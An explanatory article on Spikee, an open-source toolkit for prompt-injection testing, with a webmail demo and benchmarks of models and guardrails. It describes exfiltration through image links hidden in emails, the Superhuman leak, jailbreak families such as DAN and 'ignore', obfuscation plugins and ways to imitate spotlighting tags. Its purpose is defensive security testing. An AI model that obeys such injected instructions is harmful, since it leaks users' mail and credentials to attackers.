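# Spikee: Donato Capitella's open-source toolkit for testing prompt injection

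## What Spikee is and how it builds a test set

Spikee, short for Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation, is an open-source command-line toolkit for testing the security of large language models (LLMs) and the applications built on them. It measures how often a model carries out instructions that an attacker has slipped into the text it reads. Testers also use it on guardrails, the separate filters that try to detect and block malicious text. Its lead developer, according to a speaker biography from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is Donato Capitella, a consultant with more than 15 years in offensive security and software engineering. He released the toolkit in January 2025 at the security company WithSecure. Reversec, the consultancy that grew out of WithSecure's consulting unit, now develops it.

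### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose a mail service has a button that summarises the inbox. When the user presses it, the application joins the recent messages into one block of text, puts a request for a summary in front and sends everything to a model. One of the messages is from an attacker. It contains an ordinary paragraph about holiday cover, followed by an instruction for the model to find anything confidential in the other messages and write it into the web address of an image. If the model follows the instruction, the summary includes the image. The browser then tries to fetch it without any further action by the user, and that request sends the confidential text to the attacker's server.

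This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's or the user's. In January 2026 the developer Simon Willison described a real case that worked almost exactly this way. A hostile email made the assistant Superhuman AI send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The application's security policy allowed images from a Google domain, and Google Forms stores data sent to it in an image request.

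Superhuman issued a fix, but blocking one route out doesn't remove the underlying weakness. A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). As the security researcher Ariel Fogel said in a talk covered in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), no reliable mechanism enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever content the system has fetched. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker's input runs as a database command, by using prepared statements, which keep the command and the data apart. Capitella drew that comparison in a 2024 podcast interview, Practical AI's *Threat modeling LLM apps*, and said that nobody knows how to fix prompt injection in the same way.

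Jailbreaking is closely related to prompt injection, and people often confuse the two. A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets around a model's trained refusals, so that it explains how to build a bomb or says something hateful. The person who types the prompt also reads the answer. Prompt injection usually has a separate victim, whose mail or account the attacker is targeting. Reversec's *Spikee* (2025), the project's website, likewise distinguishes generic jailbreaks, which attack the model directly, from prompt injection, which exploits the application and can reach its other users.

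Capitella cares mostly about the victim of an attack. When the podcast's host asked him which LLM was the most secure, he answered that the question meant little, like asking whether a knife is secure. He would rather ask what data the model can see, what an attacker can write into its input, and whose information is at stake. He also predicted that within a year or two people would worry much less about models giving out drug or bomb recipes, and admitted that "a lot of people hate me when I say this". That forecast is debatable, and Spikee has since acquired datasets for harmful content. But it seems right for a company with a mail summariser to test for data leaks first, since a leaked mailbox would harm the company far more than a rude summary.

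So the attacks in Spikee's own core datasets aim at results that a security tester would recognise from ordinary web applications. One is data exfiltration, as in the image trick above. Another is cross-site scripting (XSS), where the model's answer contains script code that runs in the victim's browser if the application displays the answer without sanitising it. A third is resource exhaustion, where the attack pushes the model into very long output, which costs money and ties up the service. The abstract of 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), a conference talk about the toolkit, contrasts such outcomes with "unsafe conversations" and vague talk of AI risk. These outcomes are also easier to check, because a program can detect script in a response, whereas deciding whether a conversation was "unsafe" takes a person or another model.

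### From client work to Reversec

Capitella says he "stumbled" into the field. He was a penetration tester, someone who breaks into clients' systems at their request, and had begun studying how ChatGPT worked out of curiosity when clients began asking about the security of what they were building. *Spikee*, the tutorial that introduced the toolkit, describes a year of the resulting security assessments. Many covered features inside larger products, such as summarisation, tagging or decision-making in automated workflows, and the main question each time was prompt injection.

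Spikee was released in late January 2025, judging by the month in the tutorial's web address and a timestamp from the 23rd in a sample results file. On 23 January, WithSecure announced in a stock exchange notice, *Inside information* (2025), that it was selling its consulting business to Neqst, a Swedish investment firm. WithSecure would move the business into a new group and sell the shares of that group's parent company. Salmon (2025), in *Reversec launches with offensive approach to cybersecurity*, reported that the unit, renamed Reversec, launched as an independent company on 30 April. The sale closed on 31 May, when WithSecure (2025) said that about 230 employees were transferring to the buyer. The code moved a little later. Version 0.3.1 of Reversec's *Spikee* carried the new company's name but was still in a WithSecure repository.

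### Two stages

Spikee writes attacks and runs them in separate steps. The command `spikee generate` builds a dataset from a folder of ingredients. Each line of the dataset file is one complete test, with the text to send and a way to tell whether the attack worked. The command `spikee test` sends each entry to a target, the module that connects Spikee to the system under test and returns its response. Another module, the judge, uses the response to decide whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of entries that succeed. Version 0.9.4, described in Reversec's *Spikee*, keeps these steps separate.

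Because the dataset is an ordinary file, a tester can run the same attacks before and after a fix, or against two competing models, and compare the results directly. The tester can also export the dataset for Burp Suite, a program that web testers already use. The attacks in the file don't adapt to the target's responses. Later versions of Spikee add dynamic attacks, which try further variations during the test, but the dataset itself contains only patterns that were already known. That is mostly adequate for Reversec's aim, which, according to the README for version 0.2.2, is to find out how easily a system can be exploited and whether off-the-shelf techniques are enough or an attacker would need something new.

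### From seed folder to test entry

Spikee generates a test set from a seed folder with three main files. One holds documents, which are ordinary emails or articles like those the application would normally process. Another holds jailbreaks, used here in a narrower sense than above to mean only the wording that tries to make the model drop its current task or rules. Some jailbreaks announce new instructions, some claim an emergency or a debugging session, and some use the old "DAN" persona, a character who will supposedly "do anything now". The third file holds instructions for what the attacker wants the model to do, such as leak data through an image link.

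Spikee builds each payload by pairing a jailbreak, which is meant to make the model comply, with an instruction, which states the attacker's goal. Because the two are kept separate, a tester can swap either one. A tester with a new jailbreak adds one line to the jailbreak file, and Spikee pairs it with every instruction when it builds the next dataset. Testers can also label entries in both files by language, so that Spikee pairs a jailbreak only with instructions in the same language.

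Spikee then inserts the payload into a document, at the end by default. The tester can also choose the start or middle, but a placeholder in the document overrides this setting. Injection delimiters surround the payload with line breaks, parentheses, or code-block markers. A real attacker would choose both the position and the delimiters, and a model may not treat text in parentheses the same way as a separate paragraph, so Spikee can generate each version for testing.

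Spotlighting is a defence in which a developer marks untrusted text, for instance with data tags around a whole email, so that the model treats everything between them as data. Spikee can wrap its documents in such markers and test whether they help. Its default marker is just a line break on either side, which is hardly any spotlighting. The defence has a weakness because the tags are text in the same sequence as the email, so an attacker can try to imitate them, and Spikee has a module for doing this.

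How much of the prompt Spikee should write depends on the target. A bare model has no application around it, so the tester chooses the full-prompt format. Spikee then supplies the task ("summarise this", or a question about the text), the document containing the payload and, optionally, a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. An application builds its own prompt around the user input, and an outsider can't change that, so the tester generates only the input, such as the body of an email. User input is the default format in the README for version 0.4.2 of Reversec's *Spikee*, and has been since version 0.4.1. Before that, the default was the full prompt.

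Each entry also includes a test of success. The simplest is a canary, a string or pattern whose presence in the response is taken to show that the model carried out the injected instruction. For a scripting attack the canary can be the script itself, and for exfiltration it can be the opening of the image link. Checking for a canary takes no second model and gives the same result every time, but it can count failed attacks as successes. A canary that matches only the fixed part of a link doesn't show whether the model put the right secret after it, and a summariser that quotes the hostile email word for word may produce a match without having obeyed anything. Such quoting hardly matters for scripting, since quoted script can still run in a careless application, but for exfiltration the tester has to read the responses marked successful before reporting a leak.

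Plugins transform the payload while Spikee generates the dataset. The built-in options include swapping letters for digits, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters), Morse code, invisible Unicode characters and translation. Most are based on the idea that a filter trained on plain English may miss a transformed payload that the main model can still read. Testers can chain plugins so that each works on the output of the one before. They can also protect part of a payload from changes, for example when the response has to reproduce a web address exactly.

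Spikee can also use standalone inputs, which are finished attack prompts that it copies into the dataset unchanged rather than combining from parts. This suits public collections, such as the roughly 1,400 real jailbreak prompts from Discord, Reddit and similar places that one optional seed folder in the Spikee documentation draws on. Because these prompts aren't built from separate parts, users can't compare the parts afterwards.

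### The arithmetic of the December 2024 dataset

The first release came with a dataset called targeted-12-2024, which Reversec also used for its early model benchmark. According to the published figures, the dataset has 1,912 entries, 956 of them without a system message. The figures don't list the ingredients, so the following factors are inferred from the counts per type.

| Factor | Number | What the published figures show |
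|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 34 | 16 types, each with a multiple of 28 entries |
| Instructions | 7 | 5 types, each with a multiple of 136 entries |
| Tasks | 2 | summarisation and question answering, 476 entries each |
| Marker settings | 2 | two data markers in the generation command |

Multiplying these numbers gives 34 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 952 entries. Four more have no task, jailbreak or instruction type, as standalone inputs would, and bring the total to 956. Writing every entry once with a system message and once without gives 1,912. Reversec's guardrail test used 238 malicious prompts derived from the same dataset, which matches the number of distinct payloads before tasks and markers are added (34 × 7).

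If this is right, no factor is left to account for different documents within a task. The test set would have used either one document for both tasks or one for each, with all its variety coming from the attacks.

Spikee combines each of 34 jailbreaks with each of 7 instructions under the same conditions, producing 238 payloads without anyone writing them by hand. So if entries with an "emergency" jailbreak succeed more often than those with an apologetic one, the difference can't come from one of them having had easier goals. Spikee's analysis command breaks the success rate down by jailbreak type, instruction type, task, position, delimiter, marker, language and plugin. This breakdown is probably more useful than the overall score to someone who has to fix an application.

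The overall success rate partly reflects how many variants of each attack the dataset's author wrote. Each jailbreak wording appears in 28 of the 952 combined entries, with only the goal, the task or the markers changed, so the entries are far from independent trials. A single wording that always works adds almost three percentage points to the success rate of the 956-entry set. Two of the seven instructions are scripting attacks and only one is exfiltration through an image. Attacks would therefore succeed about 28% of the time against a model that resisted everything except scripting, and about 14% of the time against one that resisted everything except exfiltration, though the second model could easily be the worse choice for a mail summariser.

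The size of the dataset matters because each entry means a paid call to a model or a request to a client's live system. Each new jailbreak adds 56 entries to the full dataset, and each new instruction adds 272. Placing payloads at the start, middle and end, instead of only at the end, would increase the total from 1,912 entries to 5,720. Plugins can add far more. The scrambling plugin `best_of_n` makes 50 variants of an entry by default, so it would add 47,600 entries to the 952 combinations, before doubling for the system message.

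Spikee can cut this down. According to the Spikee command reference, filters restrict generation to certain languages, jailbreak types or instruction types. The test command can also run a random sample. A 15% sample of the targeted dataset has about 287 entries, and repeat runs pick the same ones unless the tester changes the sampling seed. Capitella prefers to start smaller because he considers running thousands of generic payloads against one feature costly, slow and inefficient. For the webmail application in his tutorial, he kept a single instruction, which produced 60 entries.

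## Testing an application: the webmail example

The mail summariser from the opening example is a demo application called LLM Webmail, which Capitella tests from start to finish in his January 2025 tutorial for the company that is now Reversec. The code is public in Reversec Labs' *LLM Mailbox* repository, which describes the application as deliberately vulnerable and meant for security testers to practise on. The developers chose a summariser to show that prompt injection can also affect applications that aren't chatbots.

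### What the attacker is after

The test mailbox holds three messages. The first is a colleague's reminder about a project meeting. The second is an automated message from a fictional service, MockService, with a link for resetting the user's password. The link contains a code that works for 24 hours, and anyone who has the code can presumably take over the account. The third message comes from the attacker, who can only send an email and can't read the mailbox or change the application's prompt. On many real services, an attacker could also make sure there is a code to steal by entering the victim's address in the "forgot password" form.

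The attack is the image trick from the opening example, with the reset code as the secret. The injected instruction tells the model to add the code, in Base64, to the end of the image's address. The attacker's server only has to log the request and doesn't need to return an image, so the user might see only a broken picture.

To build a dataset for this one goal, Capitella copies the seed folder of Spikee's benchmark dataset, deletes every instruction except the one for stealing the reset code, and uses a dull email about holiday cover as the document. The dataset has 60 entries because each of 30 jailbreak wordings (slightly fewer than in the benchmark) appears once on a separate line and once in parentheses. With the benchmark's seven instructions, there would have been 420 entries, most of them for goals unrelated to passwords.

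A client usually pays for a few days of testing, and 44CON's abstract presents the toolkit as part of a method for such time-constrained assessments. Capitella and his colleague Thomas Cross still recommended narrow datasets in June 2026, in a talk at OWASP's conference in Vienna. They proposed matching the dataset to the application's logic and the limits of the engagement. However, the 60 entries don't test for other goals. The tester would need another small dataset to find out whether the summary page would also run an attacker's script, for example.

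### Sending the emails with Burp Suite

Burp Suite, made by PortSwigger, can intercept the traffic between a tester's browser and a web application. PortSwigger's *Burp Intruder* (2026) describes a Burp Suite tool that sends the same web request repeatedly, inserting a different payload at a marked position each time.

In the demo, the summary request contains the text of the emails. The tester presses the summary button, intercepts the request and passes it to Intruder, then deletes the text of one email and marks the gap. Spikee can write the dataset as a plain text file with one hostile email per line, escaping line breaks and quotation marks so they don't corrupt the request. Intruder fills the gap with each line in turn. Capitella advises agreeing on a request rate with the client, or sending one request at a time if in doubt. The tester also sets Burp to search the responses for the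 canary to see which emails worked.

This takes no programming, but it relies on the demo accepting the emails and returning the summary in a single exchange. A real mail service would probably keep the messages on its own server. To test it, someone would have to repeat the following steps 60 times: deliver the hostile email, log in as the victim, ask for a summary and collect the result.

### Writing a target

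A custom target can automate all of that. Capitella's is a short Python file with one function, which takes the text of a hostile email from Spikee, sends it to the application with the two legitimate messages, and returns the summary. Spikee then applies the judge and records the result. The tester has to regenerate the dataset in Spikee's own format, because the Burp file contains only the emails, without the labels and canaries that Spikee needs for judging and analysis.

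Spikee can build the hostile emails without knowing how the application works, and the judge needs only the text of the response. The target contains the details of the particular system, such as its address, how to log in, which field takes the email and where the answer appears. Spikee includes targets for the common model providers, but it can't include one for a company's own mail application because these details differ for every client. Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, the documentation for version 0.9.4, calls writing a target "typically step one of most engagements". Capitella and Cross's talk also covered applications that communicate over WebSockets (connections that stay open for messages in both directions), where a tester can't simply replay one request.

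A mistake in the target can make an application look safer than it is. If the application's reply contains no summary, Capitella's function returns "No summary available." That phrase contains no canary, so Spikee would count the entry as a failed attack, even if the application had malfunctioned. The tutorial's run reported no errors, but the error count wouldn't include cases like this. A tester should read some of the failures too before trusting a low success rate.

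### Nineteen successes out of sixty

Spikee marked 19 of the 60 attacks as successful, an attack success rate of 31.67%. Twelve of the 30 attacks with the payload on its own line succeeded, as did 7 of the 30 with the payload in parentheses.

A single success would have been enough to show that someone who can only send an email can get a link of their choosing into the summary. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of finding an "existence proof", and testers have traditionally used red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to produce it. Before reporting a stolen password code, the tester has to make two more checks. The first is to decode the text at the end of the link and compare it with the real code, because the canary may not check that they match. The second is to open one of the successful summaries in a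 browser and see whether a request arrives at a server under the tester's control, because the theft happens in the browser and both of Capitella's methods read the application's raw response.

The rate is far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Most published error bars for model tests rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets and found that these error bars were usually too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, an older formula for proportions. For 19 successes out of 60, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 44%.

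The results for individual jailbreak families are far less certain still. Spikee's analysis lists 15 families, and since it sent every wording twice, a family with two entries contains a single wording. These are seven of the families, with Wilson intervals calculated from the tutorial's counts:

| Jailbreak family | Wordings | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 2 of 2 | 34–100% |
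| No limits | 2 | 3 of 4 | 30–95% |
| New task | 2 | 3 of 4 | 30–95% |
| Test | 5 | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Ignore | 3 | 2 of 6 | 10–70% |
| DAN | 3 | 0 of 6 | 0–39% |
| Emergency | 1 | 0 of 2 | 0–66% |

"Training" has the highest success rate, 100%, but that is based on one sentence that worked both times it was used. Seven of the 15 families had no successes, but about four would be expected to have none even if every entry had the same 32% chance. Some families probably are better than others against this application, but sixty entries are too few to rank them. The intervals in the table are, if anything, too narrow, because they treat two uses of the same wording as independent trials.

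The gap between the delimiters could also be chance. If the delimiter made no difference, a gap of 12 to 7 or larger would occur about 27% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. That calculation ignores the pairing of the entries. A better test would use only the wordings that worked with one delimiter and failed with the other, but the published totals don't identify them. In the case most favourable to a real difference, five wordings worked only on a separate line and none worked only in parentheses, and chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. The easiest way to settle the question would be to send the same 60 emails several more times.

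The 31.67% figure is an average over 30 wordings that Spikee's developers happened to collect, not the probability that an attacker would steal a code from a real mailbox. Attackers would not choose among these wordings at random, and one who knew about the "training" sentence would start with it. They can also try again. A wording that works with probability p per email works at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so one that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 emails. However, a real theft also requires the user to ask for a summary while the code is valid and the browser to load the image, and the test measured neither of these conditions.

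Capitella himself warns that a low rate doesn't make an application secure, since a more determined attacker can adapt to its responses.

### Comparing the rate before and after a fix

Capitella sees two uses for the results. Testers can use working payloads to demonstrate the risk to the product's decision-makers, who may find a stolen reset code more convincing than a percentage. Developers can use the success rate as a benchmark when they change the system message or add a guardrail. He writes that a significant fall in the rate indicates that the change was effective.

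Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be soundly compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. The first condition is easy to break by accident. Spikee can retry each entry until it succeeds, and a test that allows five attempts per entry will normally give a higher rate than a test that allows one, even if the application hasn't changed. Tests before and after a fix therefore need the same entries and the same number of allowed attempts. Using the same entries also lets the tester see which attacks stopped working. If six of the 19 successful attacks stopped working and none of the 41 failures began to succeed, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if the fix had no effect.

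Accuracy is harder to guarantee, because a fix can change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two equally vulnerable systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

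If the developers of the webmail application instruct the model to warn users about suspicious emails, it may start quoting the hostile link in its warnings. Spikee may then count those warnings as successful attacks, although the model has refused the injected instruction. The measured success rate could also be too low. If the developers block only the web address that the tester used, the rate drops to zero, but an attacker with a different address still gets through. Testers therefore need to read the responses behind the rate and include at least a few attacks that the developers haven't seen.

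### Defences around the model

The controls that Capitella recommends mostly assume that some injections will succeed. His team collected them in WithSecure's *LLM Applications Security Canvas*, a one-page diagram of the checks that developers can put around a model. Capitella said on Practical AI that the team made it because clients who had to ship a product needed to know what to do about the risks in OWASP's top ten list. Its first rule is that developers should treat the model as untrusted.

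Capitella considers the checks on the model's output the most important. The canvas tells developers to allow only the types of content that the application needs and to block links, scripts and Markdown images (images that the model adds by writing short text markup) unless an approved list permits them. A mail summary doesn't need images from strangers' servers. If the application removed them all, none of the 19 successful attacks could deliver the code through an image, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions. The canvas also recommends a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that tells the browser where a page may load content from. An approved list has to be strict because an attacker may be able to collect data through a trusted company's domain, as the Superhuman case showed.

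Blocking only images would not be enough. Capitella described an attack on Google's Gemini in which the poisoned answer ended with a link offering an upgrade to a newer version, and clicking the link disclosed private information. A filter that also blocked links would stop this attack, but not a summary containing a plain-text instruction to send money somewhere. Capitella concedes that such output is hard to catch.

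On the input side, the canvas lists limits on length, format and language, filters for known injection patterns, and spotlighting. It also lists suspending users who keep triggering the filters. Some checks don't need another model. For example, a mail application can check the sender's domain, as mail filters have done for years. Capitella points out that a language model used as a filter is itself open to prompt injection. In his BSidesLuxembourg talk, *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* (Capitella, 2026), he said that prompt-based guardrails tend to fail against determined attackers and that developers must combine them with controls in the application.

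The demo can only write a summary. If it could also send or delete mail, an injection could do harm without any image, and filtering the text on the screen wouldn't help. Capitella's team looked at browser agents that could click anywhere on a page and type into it. A hostile page could contain instructions for such an agent to abandon its task, open the user's mailbox and fetch a login code. WithSecure recommends giving the model the least access it needs, limiting what each function can do, and having a person approve every sensitive action. The system that carries out an action should also independently check whether it is allowed, so that an injection can't make a summariser send mail without permission.

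## Testing models and guardrails: the published benchmarks

A company often has to choose a model, and perhaps a guardrail, before it has an application to test. In early 2025, Reversec used Spikee 0.1 to benchmark models and guardrails. Nearly all of them now have successors, so the scores are no longer a good basis for choosing between them. The benchmarks are still useful because they show the effect of adding spotlighting and how much a guardrail's precision depends on the mix of texts in the test.

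### Nineteen models and four set-ups

Reversec sent the 1,912-entry dataset to 19 models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token and so gives nearly the same answer each time. Each model faced the attacks in four set-ups: a bare prompt, a prompt with spotlighting, a prompt with a system message, and a prompt with both. Going by the dataset's composition, each set-up had about 476 entries, split evenly between summarisation and question answering. These are the attack success rates for 11 of the models:

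| Model | Bare prompt | Spotlighting | System message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 27% | 41% | 22% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 47% | 41% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 69% | 48% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 77% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 83% | 83% | 40% |
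| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 85% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 88% | 89% | 91% |

With the bare prompt, attack success rates ranged from 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 90% for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 followed 46% of the attacks and the 27-billion-parameter version followed 70%, but GPT-4o mini did worse than the larger GPT-4o. Of the 19 models, 17 were easier to attack when summarising than when answering a question.

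### Spotlighting alone made most models worse

Spotlighting on its own raised the attack success rate for 15 of the 19 models. Eight of the increases were four points or less, too small to mean much when the test used only 34 jailbreak wordings. The other seven were between 8 and 17 points, including GPT-4o's rise from 57% to 69%. No model's rate fell by more than six points.

The markers worked much better alongside a system message. GPT-4o's rate fell to 29%, and the rates for both o1 models fell to 0%. GPT-4o mini had the strangest results. Its rate rose from 74% to 83% with either markers or a system message alone, but fell to 40% with both. A developer who tested each measure separately would have rejected both. o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini Flash models showed the same pattern, though it was less extreme in some cases.

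The two measures made little difference to other models. Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 88% and 91% in all four set-ups. Both Mixtral models and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with both measures than with neither.

Reversec doesn't explain these results. The special status of system messages in many models can't fully account for them. The o1 models didn't accept system messages, so Reversec put the same text at the start of the ordinary prompt, and their attack success rates still fell to 0%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to give system instructions priority over other text, yet a system message alone made the model easier to attack in Spikee's test. Jia and colleagues' own attack, a combination of well-known tricks, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against the model on two benchmarks.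 Spikee's 74% is similar, although the attacks and the scoring differ.

Later evidence on spotlighting is just as mixed. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a paper about protecting agents that use tools, includes six comparisons of spotlighting with no defence on banking and Slack tasks. With spotlighting, attack success fell in three and rose in three. For Qwen3-Coder 30B, it rose from 30% to 38% on the banking tasks but fell from 72% to 58% on the Slack tasks. So developers probably can't tell from someone else's benchmark whether spotlighting will help them. They have to run the same attacks with and without it, using their own model, prompt and task.

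The average over tasks can mislead as well. GPT-4o mini's 40% with both measures is the average of 60% for summarisation and 19% for question answering. For the developer of a mail summariser, the 60% is the relevant figure.

A rate of 0% also doesn't prove that the model did its job, since a model that returned an empty summary would score 0% too. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) scores models separately on security and fidelity, and no configuration did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence scored 47.8% on security and 96.5% on fidelity. SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, raised security to 99.3% on two Llama models, but their fidelity was only 71% to 74%.

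### Newer models

In July 2025 Reversec still described updated benchmarks as "planned". Reversec Labs' documentation for version 0.9.4 recommends a newer dataset, cybersec-2026-01, but includes no model scores for it.

The security startup Gray Swan ran a competition to test more recent models. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models working as agents, such as email assistants or coding tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

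The 90% and 8.5% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a fall of that size in a year or so. The competitors also had to conceal their attacks, and their attempts include every failed experiment on the way to a working attack. Even 0.5% isn't very reassuring, since an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both 2025 models.

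Bare models may also be the wrong thing to test. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and Backes (2026) found that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually set up for experiments. They also found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones, which gives some support to Spikee's reliance on familiar wordings.

### Five guardrail configurations

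Reversec tested the guardrails on 238 malicious prompts from the same dataset and 30 benign documents. InjecGuard is a small open-source classifier. Azure Prompt Shields and AWS Bedrock Guardrails are services from Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's PromptGuard is an open model that gives each text two scores, one for jailbreaks (explicit attempts to override the system prompt) and one for injections (out-of-place instructions, or text that looks like a prompt). Reversec tested the two scores separately, each with its own threshold for raising an alarm.

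Recall is the share of malicious texts that the guardrail catches. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are malicious.

Azure Prompt Shields caught 217 of the 238 malicious prompts, a recall of 91.18%. It also flagged 4 of the 30 benign documents, a false positive rate of 13.33%. Of its 221 alarms, 217 were correct, a precision of 98.19%. The counts for the other guardrails follow from Reversec's percentages in the same way. The last column is recalculated for traffic in which 1% of texts are malicious.

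| Guardrail | Attacks caught, of 238 | Benign documents flagged, of 30 | Precision in the test | Precision with 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 238 | 1 | 99.6% | 23% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 217 | 4 | 98.2% | 6.5% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 209 | 1 | 99.5% | 21% |
| PromptGuard, injection score | 180 | 10 | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| PromptGuard, jailbreak score | 105 | 3 | 97.2% | 4.3% |

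Reversec also published each guardrail's accuracy, the share of all 268 texts that it classified correctly. This figure is best ignored because 238 of the texts were malicious, so a filter that blocked every text would have an accuracy of 88.81%, the same as AWS Bedrock Guardrails.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision in the test is high for the same reason. Nearly nine in ten of the texts were attacks, so even a careless alarm was likely to be right. Real inboxes are very different. If a guardrail has recall r and false positive rate f, and a share m of the traffic is malicious, then

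precision = r × m / (r × m + f × (1 − m)).

If Azure Prompt Shields checked 10,000 emails, of which 100 were attacks, then at the rates in Reversec's test it would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 1,320 of the 9,900 ordinary emails. Only 91 of its 1,411 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 6.5%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates would be the same as in the test.

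The assumed 1% attack rate is probably too high for most mail services, so it would overstate the guardrail's precision. At one attack per thousand emails, precision would be below 1%. At a 1% attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 13% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct.

False alarms also make it risky to suspend users who keep triggering a filter. At a false positive rate of 13%, about half of innocent users would set off at least three alarms in their first 20 messages, if the alarms were independent.

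### What 30 benign documents can establish

It is hard to say whether Azure's true false positive rate is near 13%, because the 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 30 runs from about 5% to 30%. If 1% of traffic were malicious, that range would put Azure's precision between 3% and 15%. For the guardrails that flagged one document, the interval runs from under 1% to about 17%. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as that between Azure's four false alarms and AWS's one would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

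More benign documents would have been easy to add. Even a guardrail with no false alarms on 30 documents could have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9%, a tester would need about 325 benign documents with no false alarms. They should come from the application's own traffic, since a filter that rarely flags news articles may still wrongly flag password-reset emails.

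The test's recall figures are more reliable, because they come from 238 attacks. But those attacks were variations on 34 wordings and used none of the disguises that later versions of Spikee can add, so the figures apply only to attacks that anyone could have copied.

### Getting past the filter is only half an attack

A payload that passes a guardrail still has to work on the model behind it, as the documentation for Reversec's version 0.5.2 notes about its own guardrail tests. The published totals don't show whether the 21 payloads that Azure Prompt Shields missed would all fail against a particular model or would be the ones that work best.

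For the same reason, recall can overstate how much protection a guardrail adds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 96% of the attacks without one, so most of the attacks a guardrail caught would have failed anyway. To measure the added protection, a tester has to attack the whole application with the guardrail on and then off.

### Later tests of detectors

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters on far more benign text. Its main test set had 3,918 examples, about half of them attacks. Shire and Kim added 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which discuss subjects such as security or system prompts without attempting an attack. A second annotator checked a sample of 200 without seeing the first annotator's labels, and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was benign.

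ProtectAI's open detector caught 85.8% of the attacks and flagged 21.6% of the hard-benign prompts. DeBERTa-PI caught 94.4% of the attacks but flagged 80.4% of the hard-benign prompts. PromptGuard 2, the successor to the model in Reversec's test, caught only 36.9% of the attacks and flagged 15.2% of the hard-benign prompts.

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own. The best had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.988, but it still flagged about 31% of the hard-benign prompts that came from public collections. None of the three could keep its F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of those prompts, at any threshold.

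These prompts are meant to provoke false alarms, and Shire and Kim warn against treating the results as rates for ordinary traffic. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign text. Even at that rate, if 1% of the traffic were malicious, only about 45% of the text it flagged would be malicious.

Vocabulary seems to be part of the trouble. Li and Liu had already found in *InjecGuard* (2024) that detectors learn to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, so they flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing such trigger words. Four open-source detectors, including PromptGuard, classified fewer than 60% of them correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Shire and Kim found a similar problem with a simple list of suspicious phrases, which caught 3.5% of the attacks in their main test but flagged 22.9% of the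 hard-benign prompts.

Li and Liu built InjecGuard to correct this. They fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, noted which ones it misclassified as attacks, and trained it further on 1,000 harmless examples containing them. InjecGuard's perfect recall in Reversec's test is impressive, but the test may have favored it, because Li and Liu had added training attacks in formats such as emails, Markdown and image links, which are close to what Spikee produces.

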